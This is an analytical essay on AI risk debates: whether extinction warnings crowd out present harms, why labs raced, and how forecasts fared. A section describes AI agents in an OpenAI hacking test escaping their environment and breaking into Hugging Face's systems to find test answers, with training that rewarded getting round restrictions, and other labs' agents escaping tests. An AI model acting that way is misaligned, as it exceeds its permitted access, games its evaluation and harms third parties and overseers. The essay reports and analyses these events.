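They thought extinction possible but very unlikely, and compared the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, the argument that damnation would be so terrible that it is safer to believe in God, however doubtful his existence. A loss treated as infinite outweighs every finite problem at any probability above zero. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but it doesn't answer someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the probability of extinction above 10%. If he is right, extinction is a pressing problem by any ordinary standard.

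Richards and colleagues also granted that talk of rogue superintelligence could help by making politicians and the public notice AI safety. That weakens their argument, because it implies that attention to one danger from AI can increase attention to others. Someone drawn to the subject by a frightening headline may go on to read about face recognition. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* holds that this is the normal pattern.

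Some critics sharply separate real harms from imaginary ones. An article in Communications of the ACM, written soon after a program beat a world champion at Go, argued that the case for danger from superintelligence rested on "mere logical possibility". It called automation the real threat, citing reports that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western countries within a few decades. But those job losses were also a forecast. American unemployment was still below 5% in 2026, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

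*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sorts the risks of AI into "observable" and "speculative" ones and says that confusing them has three consequences: money and policy go towards controlling something that nobody can yet study; the biggest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law; and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. El Louadi calls these consequences observable but doesn't measure any of them. He also counts job losses as observable, but his figure of 300 million is for jobs at risk, not jobs already lost.

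Experts don't seem to separate present harms from the risks of superintelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. All three are already problems and would be worse with more capable AI.

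### Five headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one experiment. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

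Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

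| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

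If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers for immediate harms would be negative. The only negative one is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study found no fall. After adjustment, only three effects in the table were significant: the two rises in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks on the five-point scale, and the rise of 0.18 in its perceived capability to cause immediate harms. That last result suggests, if anything, that reading about extinction makes people think AI is more dangerous in general.

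Whatever they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is strange if they took "existential" literally.

Hoes and Gilardi's title claims slightly more than their data support. Their experiments measure only the effect of reading five more headlines, and all participants had already lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were all over the news. If a year of those warnings had made people less worried about discrimination, the control group would be less worried too, and the experiments would not detect that change.

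Five headlines are little exposure, and more can have a much larger effect on beliefs about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. These figures don't measure whether anything else became less important to the audience.

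Ratings also let a participant give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two studies, but in their article they test the distraction claim on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, concludes that they are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

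### News and grants

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) lists several alarming headlines, including one from this year about AI killing all humans within a decade, and argues that such stories draw attention away from questions about data ownership, resource use and the concentration of power. The list shows that the subject is prominent, but finding out whether it dominates the news would require counting the other stories too.

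Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, did this for English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI. An article could count towards more than one category:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
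| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Critics have some reason to say that the press neglects AI's use of energy and water, but existential risk took up too little of the coverage to be the main cause. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental harm less (0.7% versus 2.4%).

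These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues used an AI model to sort the harms, and in a test it put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so some leading newspapers may be missing. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a paragraph about privacy on page 20. The data end nearly two years before Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post.

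There is less evidence on funding. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2023, looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when.

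The post's author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but these grants are documented. They rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but the groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, and foundations can take years to change direction.

Much of the money for preventing human extinction from AI comes from donors influenced by effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy. Without their concern about superintelligence, they might have spent it on malaria nets or pandemic prevention, so that concern may have taken money from those causes rather than from groups that work on AI's present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. Researchers are harder to replace than money because few people can audit an AI system, but nobody seems to have counted how many have moved from work on present harms to work on extinction.

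Some critics think talk of extinction did harm by attracting investment to AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they say ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. This explanation is plausible for investment after 2022, but it doesn't cover the decade before, when some of today's AI companies were founded. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks.

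### What legislators passed

Legislators have limited time, so talk of superintelligence seems more likely to crowd out present harms in law than in public opinion. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An early test came at the end of that month, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

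The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November fits her warning better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to extinction and one covered everything from democracy to fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with other harms. That division is reasonable, provided those governments act on the harms left to them.

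The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but the states have passed many narrower ones. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 in 2025 alone, 67 of which restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Two of the most prominent laws, in California and New York, were about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they require large developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and to report serious incidents quickly.

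Babwah Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had passed another 109 AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. States also passed 28 laws about data centres, some to stop electricity bills from rising. Only Illinois was close to joining California and New York with a full law on advanced models.

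If talk of superintelligence were crowding present harms out of state law, we would expect the list to include far fewer laws on those harms. Counting laws is a crude method, since one difficult bill can take more of a legislature's time than twenty easy ones. But the laws on advanced models would have to be extraordinarily time-consuming to change the conclusion.

Broad protection against discrimination by algorithms is one large exception. Babwah Brennen reports its "near total collapse" in 2026, and Colorado greatly weakened the law it had passed in 2024. Discrimination is the harm that critics such as Buolamwini care about most, but talk of superintelligence is unlikely to have caused this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and data centres. The administration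 opposed state laws on advanced models as well as those on discrimination. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes a general move from broad laws to narrow ones on particular harms, which would have hurt Colorado's approach anyway.

### When one law makes the other problem worse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that talk of superintelligence could also lead legislators to pass the wrong laws. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world and stayed under human control. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If AI is normal, they think the main dangers are inequality, surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the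 concentration of power, because people and companies will use AI to pursue their own interests.

Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Resilience often involves giving more people access to powerful AI, so they think the two approaches conflict and a compromise is unlikely to work.

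A ban on open-weight models is a good test of this question. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, alter and run the model, and the company can't take it back. Suppose a new model is excellent at finding security flaws. Releasing it is reckless if such models might soon improve themselves or escape control, because nobody could switch off every copy. If they won't, a ban mostly hurts defenders. Hospitals couldn't use the model to find flaws in their own systems, independent researchers couldn't study it, and the few companies still allowed to sell such models would face less competition. Criminals could ignore the ban or wait for someone abroad to release something similar.

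The two sides do conflict, but how much depends on how long the ban lasts. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare, but they object to relying on it because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A three-month delay could suit both sides if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their software. A permanent ban would suit only someone who expects superintelligence, and it would require ever stricter enforcement as training became cheaper.

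The right policy therefore depends largely on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a group of believers said they expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable. A policy designed for something like electricity would fail badly if that happened. But preparing for an explosion that never comes could leave governments with lasting powers over what people may build and publish.

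Policies that help in both cases are easier to find than this disagreement suggests. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. (*AI 2027* is the believers' scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.) They agreed on:

- independent audits, and more openness about how companies make their models safe
- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models
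- more technical expertise inside government
- keeping today's AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

Kapoor and Narayanan would add better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI. Parts of the California law also belong on the list. The law gives companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is useful whether the cause is a runaway superintelligence or a badly designed product.

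Agreement hasn't led to much action. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that the federal government had yet to take concrete steps even on transparency, audits and protection for researchers, which both sides want. They said this was because the government had become bad at ordinary policymaking.

### The opposite worry

Present harms might also distract people from larger ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who argued in some form that complacency delays safety work. One version was that people respond only to immediate crises, by which time it would be too late. Only one speaker argued that speculation about superintelligence obscures present harms.

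Even campaigners who want governments to prepare for catastrophe have a reason to talk about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. They suggest that campaigning on everyday harms could build support for regulating AI more widely.

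It might, but attention to present harms could also produce laws that address only those harms. A typical companion-chatbot law requires a warning that the chatbot isn't human, which may protect a lonely teenager but does nothing to slow or control an intelligence explosion. State legislatures have so far passed many more laws of this kind than laws about catastrophic risk, so if either subject is crowding out the other there, present harms are more likely to be crowding out superintelligence. But the evidence for this is no better than the evidence that superintelligence distracts from present harms. Nobody has shown that legislators would have spent the time on superintelligence if they had ignored chatbots.

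Preparing for an unlikely disaster needn't take much away from other problems. Richards and colleagues used asteroids as an example of a danger that society rightly gives a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements then settled the question. They think the danger of AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals is similar, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They want more money for research on AI's risks, with a larger share for the questions that matter if AI is a normal technology.

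## Did the belief make AI companies race and take risks?

Belief in superintelligence clearly helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders wrote about it in private messages that later came out in court. It is much harder to show that the belief made these companies careless, because companies that only wanted to beat their rivals would have had reason to take most of the same risks.

### "Someone other than Google"

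Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. One partner, Shane Legg, had titled his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had also given money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Thiel later endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as did Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. This is weak evidence of why the founders started DeepMind, but there is much better evidence of how other believers reacted to it.

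Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* suggests that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI, and the emails support this. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his plan for a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the staff would get start-up-style pay.

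A private email is usually better evidence of motive than a speech, but Altman had a reason to sound worried in this one. He wanted help from a rich man who had already warned the public about AI.

Musk's worry seems to have been real. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as fearing that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and two of OpenAI's other founders recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI and DeepMind began competing for staff almost at once. Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it.

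OpenAI's founders also planned for danger. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably work better.

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit. Musk gave it less than $45 million, and other donors gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Donors to a nonprofit get no shares, so greed is a poor explanation for these gifts. But Musk thought the sums were far too small. He wanted to announce a billion dollars to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he wrote in another email that the project needed billions a year or they should forget it. Few donors can give that much. Investors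 can, but they expect a return. Some of the commercial pressure on OpenAI today therefore comes from its founders' decision to compete with Google, which makes it hard to separate belief from profit as a cause.

Dario Amodei and six others, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of the people who founded or later led the company had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed how much AI could gain from greater scale. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found a 2022 memo in court records. In it, Amodei gave a 20–30% chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it, and wrote that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

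Anthropic also selected for people who shared its outlook. It gave recruits a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs, and one hiring manager jokingly warned a candidate to be "ready for the cult". A former employee described the prevailing attitude as putting on capes. The reasoning was that Anthropic was the responsible company, so it was responsible for Anthropic to gain power.

These records support Torres's claim that worried people started the race, at least for two of the leading companies. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google, and some of OpenAI's staff then left to build Anthropic. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, some OpenAI employees later concluded that their managers cared less about security than about keeping pace with Google and with Anthropic,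 another company that believers had founded.

The records don't show what would have happened otherwise. Google and Facebook were already spending so much in 2015 that Musk was embarrassed by a $100 million funding target for OpenAI. There would probably still have been a race without OpenAI, but it might have started later and involved fewer companies.

### Why a frightened person might join

Someone who thinks a machine might kill everyone would seem to have an excellent reason not to build it. To get from that fear to founding a company takes three more beliefs:

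1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever I do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide what happens to everyone else.
3. I would build it more carefully than the others.

Suppose a researcher thinks the leading company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe when it builds superintelligence, and that her own team would have a 20% chance. If she starts a company, she expects an even chance of finishing first, but the competition will make both companies hurry, which adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins. By her own estimates, starting the company lowers the overall risk from 30% to 28% (the average of 33% and 23%), so she should start it, even though doing so makes the leading company more dangerous.

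Joining raises the risk to 33% if she is wrong about being more careful. Even if she is right, the risk is 30.5% if she has only one chance in four of finishing first, which is still worse than staying out. The argument therefore works only for someone who can keep up with the leader, and every precaution that slows her down weakens her case for joining. She has also left out the other things she could have done, such as campaigning for a ban.

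Anyone who joins the race for these reasons makes the first belief seem more plausible to everyone else, an effect Fisher and Severini call self-reinforcing. They use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society, and divide them into a strong camp, which thinks the transformation is inevitable, and a weak camp, which thinks it only likely. They put Altman in the strong camp, citing a 2021 essay in which he called the coming future "unstoppable". They argue that if AGI does turn out to be inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

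Fisher and Severini trace the point about competition to Vinge, who thought superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. They give a good account of why the belief would push people to race, but they don't measure how strongly. Companies also race to be first with much less important things, such as folding phones. The belief makes the prize look larger, but it also makes an accident look worse, and we can't tell from the argument alone which of these influences a chief executive more.

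### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of recklessness so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and had tried to keep the test off the open internet. The AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that nobody at OpenAI had directed the break-in, and that nobody there knew about it for several days.

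OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It promised stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that its earlier controls had let it work faster.

OpenAI published a fuller report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission well before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting round restrictions, so it may have accidentally taught them part of the behaviour.

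Newport blamed OpenAI's carelessness on belief in the singularity. He thought the company was desperate for progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He also thought that people care less about the damage they do when they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He compared the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would go long enough without crashing to win a navigation contest.

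Nearly three weeks after Newport wrote this, a New York Times investigation suggested a more ordinary explanation. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints part of it, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new protections.

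Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called for a boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic, blamed a "greedy company" for making a bad choice and the government for doing nothing to stop it (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). He compared the emails to the Ford Pinto scandal of the 1970s, in which cars caught fire and critics accused Ford of putting money before safety.

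The executives' reply, which concerns a release date, is the most direct evidence of motive. But the emails were about testing in general and were sent months before the attack, and the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. A product deadline doesn't fully explain why the company was running the prototype.

OpenAI says it ran the test to find out the most its models could do, so it switched off the protections that customers' versions have. That sounds reckless in hindsight, though a company that didn't think its models might be dangerous would have had less reason to measure the danger. If OpenAI is telling the truth, it ran the test partly because it believed in the risk, and being in a hurry was one reason it ran the test badly.

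Newport argues against the commercial explanation because companies could give up agents like these and lose almost no revenue. But he overlooked the cybersecurity market, which Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, notes that OpenAI and other AI companies were already entering. A company that wants to sell a tool for finding security flaws has an obvious reason to want a high score on a hacking test.

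OpenAI's carelessness about its own secrets also fits Newport's explanation badly. Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found ways to read employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. According to Deccan Chronicle, employees had argued before ChatGPT's launch that foreign governments could easily get access to the company's technology. Someone who sincerely believed that the first to build superintelligence would decide the future should be terrified of theft. Such poor security looks more like the result of a start-up growing too fast, although a firm believer might also have decided that there was no time to improve it.

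*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, quotes Joshua Saxe, who works for an AI security company, as saying that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had expanded enormously in four years and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own systems. A reader of Newport suggested in the comments that OpenAI may just have inherited its industry's habits, since Microsoft, Google and Facebook all built things quickly and dealt with the consequences later.

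A believer wants to beat competitors because of what superintelligence will do, and an investor because of what it will earn, so their emails about deadlines would look much the same. The documents show that staff gave warnings, that executives put speed first and that the company missed several chances to stop, but they don't show why speed mattered so much to the executives. The evidence favours commercial pressure as the explanation for how OpenAI handled the warnings, while Newport's evidence for the role of belief comes mostly from sources he hasn't named.

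OpenAI's spokesman said the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its research. The company also paused training its most advanced models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). So OpenAI did not put winning above everything else, whatever made it want to win. By then, however, several state attorneys general had taken an interest in the company, and Alabama's had subpoenaed it.

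### Racing without the belief

If belief in superintelligence caused the recklessness, companies and governments without the belief should behave better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and attacked other people's computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times that the incidents were partly OpenAI's fault, because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that the other companies weren't much better.

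Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, but neither is a clear example of a company racing for ordinary reasons, without the influence of belief in an intelligence explosion. Google owns DeepMind, and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their leaders may hold the belief themselves or may only want to hire people who do.

The lobbying after the attack may be more informative. Perrigo reports that dozens of AI companies, led by the chip designer Nvidia, formed an alliance to promote open-source AI for defending against hackers. Many had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, which tend to especially alarm people who worry about superintelligence. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed a little later. Anthropic, whose leaders talk most about the danger, did not. Nvidia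 sells chips to almost anyone who trains a model, so it has a commercial reason to oppose a ban, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

Governments also race without professing the belief. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order removing regulatory and financial barriers to AI development. He signed three more in July, on data-centre infrastructure, "woke" AI and exports of American technology. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, calls the policy "utterly reckless", but a government can want more data centres and exports without expecting machines to design their own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that America "does need to win the AI race", though Warner thought it a mistake to try without any guardrails.

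National rivalry is therefore enough to make politicians talk about winning. It also strengthens the belief inside companies, because the argument that somebody else will build it anyway sounds more convincing when China is the competitor. The Washington Post found that people at Anthropic treated it as obvious that AI superior to humans is inevitable and that the United States must limit China's AI development. It is hard to tell how much of such a company's hurry comes from patriotism and how much from belief in superintelligence.

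### Promises to slow down

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives when slowing down would hurt it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped commitments to pause that had applied whether or not its rivals paused too. "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026) lists this among the complaints of Anthropic's critics.

The month before, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay in which he set out to map AI's risks and begin a "battle plan" to defeat them. He wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Mowshowitz responded in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that he was glad Amodei had warned people but disappointed by what followed from the warning. He thought Amodei had in effect reaffirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

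Someone who accepts that reasoning would see little point in promising to stop alone, since stopping would give the lead to a less careful company. The February decision to drop the commitments therefore looks like a consequence of the belief. But it also suited a company that was growing quickly and would sell shares to the public later that year. Its investors would have disliked a unilateral pause whatever they thought about superintelligence.

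In September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei went further and proposed that AI companies slow down their most advanced research. He said in television interviews that he agreed with Coxon. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, found Amodei's essay vague about what to do. The essay called for governments and companies to coordinate, and its most concrete proposal was for outside auditors to work inside Anthropic and its rivals.

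Olson thought that if Amodei really agreed with Coxon, he would stop Anthropic's work on AI that builds its own successors. She pointed out that in 1974 biologists agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. This is a useful precedent because it shows that scientists can stop racing when they are frightened enough. But stopping was probably easier for the biologists, since most of them worked in universities and nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope that they would finish first.

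An AI company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without contradicting itself. A fisherman may want a limit on everybody's catch because the lake is running out of fish, and still go out every morning until there is one. But his sincerity depends on how hard he works for the limit and whether he keeps to it afterwards, and his fishing still depletes the lake in the meantime.

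Olson's business argument partly supports Newport's explanation. She argues that much of the money still to be made from AI would come from helping ordinary companies use existing models, and that many of these companies would prefer small, cheap ones. Anthropic could therefore be very valuable without chasing superintelligence. But she also mentions that OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80% in July. If last year's abilities get cheap that quickly, an AI company may need this year's best model just to protect its profits.

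Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year. Giving up a chance to raise money counts against the view that he cares only about profit. But it may have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI would have had to explain the summer's attacks to its new shareholders.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November. Before the ceremony in Times Square, Amodei said that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe. Taken literally, Anthropic would have to keep this promise even if OpenAI did not slow down. But under his wording, Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough, so outsiders would find it hard to say that it had broken the promise.

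### Believers who accuse believers

The day before that ceremony, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to "AISN #86" (Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

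Some of the companies' harshest critics agree with them about what superintelligence could do. In 2023 the same organisers had published the statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed that one.

A year earlier, Tegmark had described this split by sorting people who worry about AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so its own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because it could be uncontrollable, help tyrants or kill everyone. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

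Both camps could sign the 2023 statement, since it said only that the danger was serious. In 2025 Tegmark helped organise another statement, this time against racing to superintelligence. He offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, but none signed. Tegmark warned against assuming that everyone at these companies belongs to Camp A, because one employee had told him he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

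Effective altruists, whom Torres blames for the race, are also divided. In an informal poll of 39 of them, 13% said nobody should ever build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of immediate pause, and another 21% wanted a pause if a particular warning sign appeared. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The sample was tiny, and one critic, who no longer identified with the movement, objected that it left out the large donors, some of whom have money in Anthropic. That objection bears on who caused the race, because a few rich people in Camp A can found a company even if many more people in Camp B ask them to stop.

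Tegmark's division helps identify which belief could have caused the recklessness. Yudkowsky and Amodei both think superintelligence might kill everyone, but only Amodei runs a company that is trying to build it. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and gave that as his reason for wanting to build it before Google did.

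## Do believers judge AI's near future worse than sceptics?

Believers have not made worse forecasts than sceptics on the few questions about AI's abilities that have been resolved. They should have done worse if belief in an intelligence explosion distorts people's judgement. In the largest test so far, the more worried of two groups gave more accurate probabilities for AI's progress, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Several believers have predicted dates that were too early, and both sides have made few checkable forecasts of harm.

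### Just before they die

Some people suspect that believers expect the singularity soon because they don't want to die. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She plotted the date each person predicted against the year they would turn 70, and the years matched every time. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

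In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly turned Maes's observation into a law named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Kelly collected all the predictions of a singularity he could find, and half of the predictors expected it before they died, assuming they lived to be 100. This is weak support for the law, because half is not a majority and most people die before 100. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. That is within Kelly's 100-year limit but 27 years after the 70th birthday used in Maes's version.

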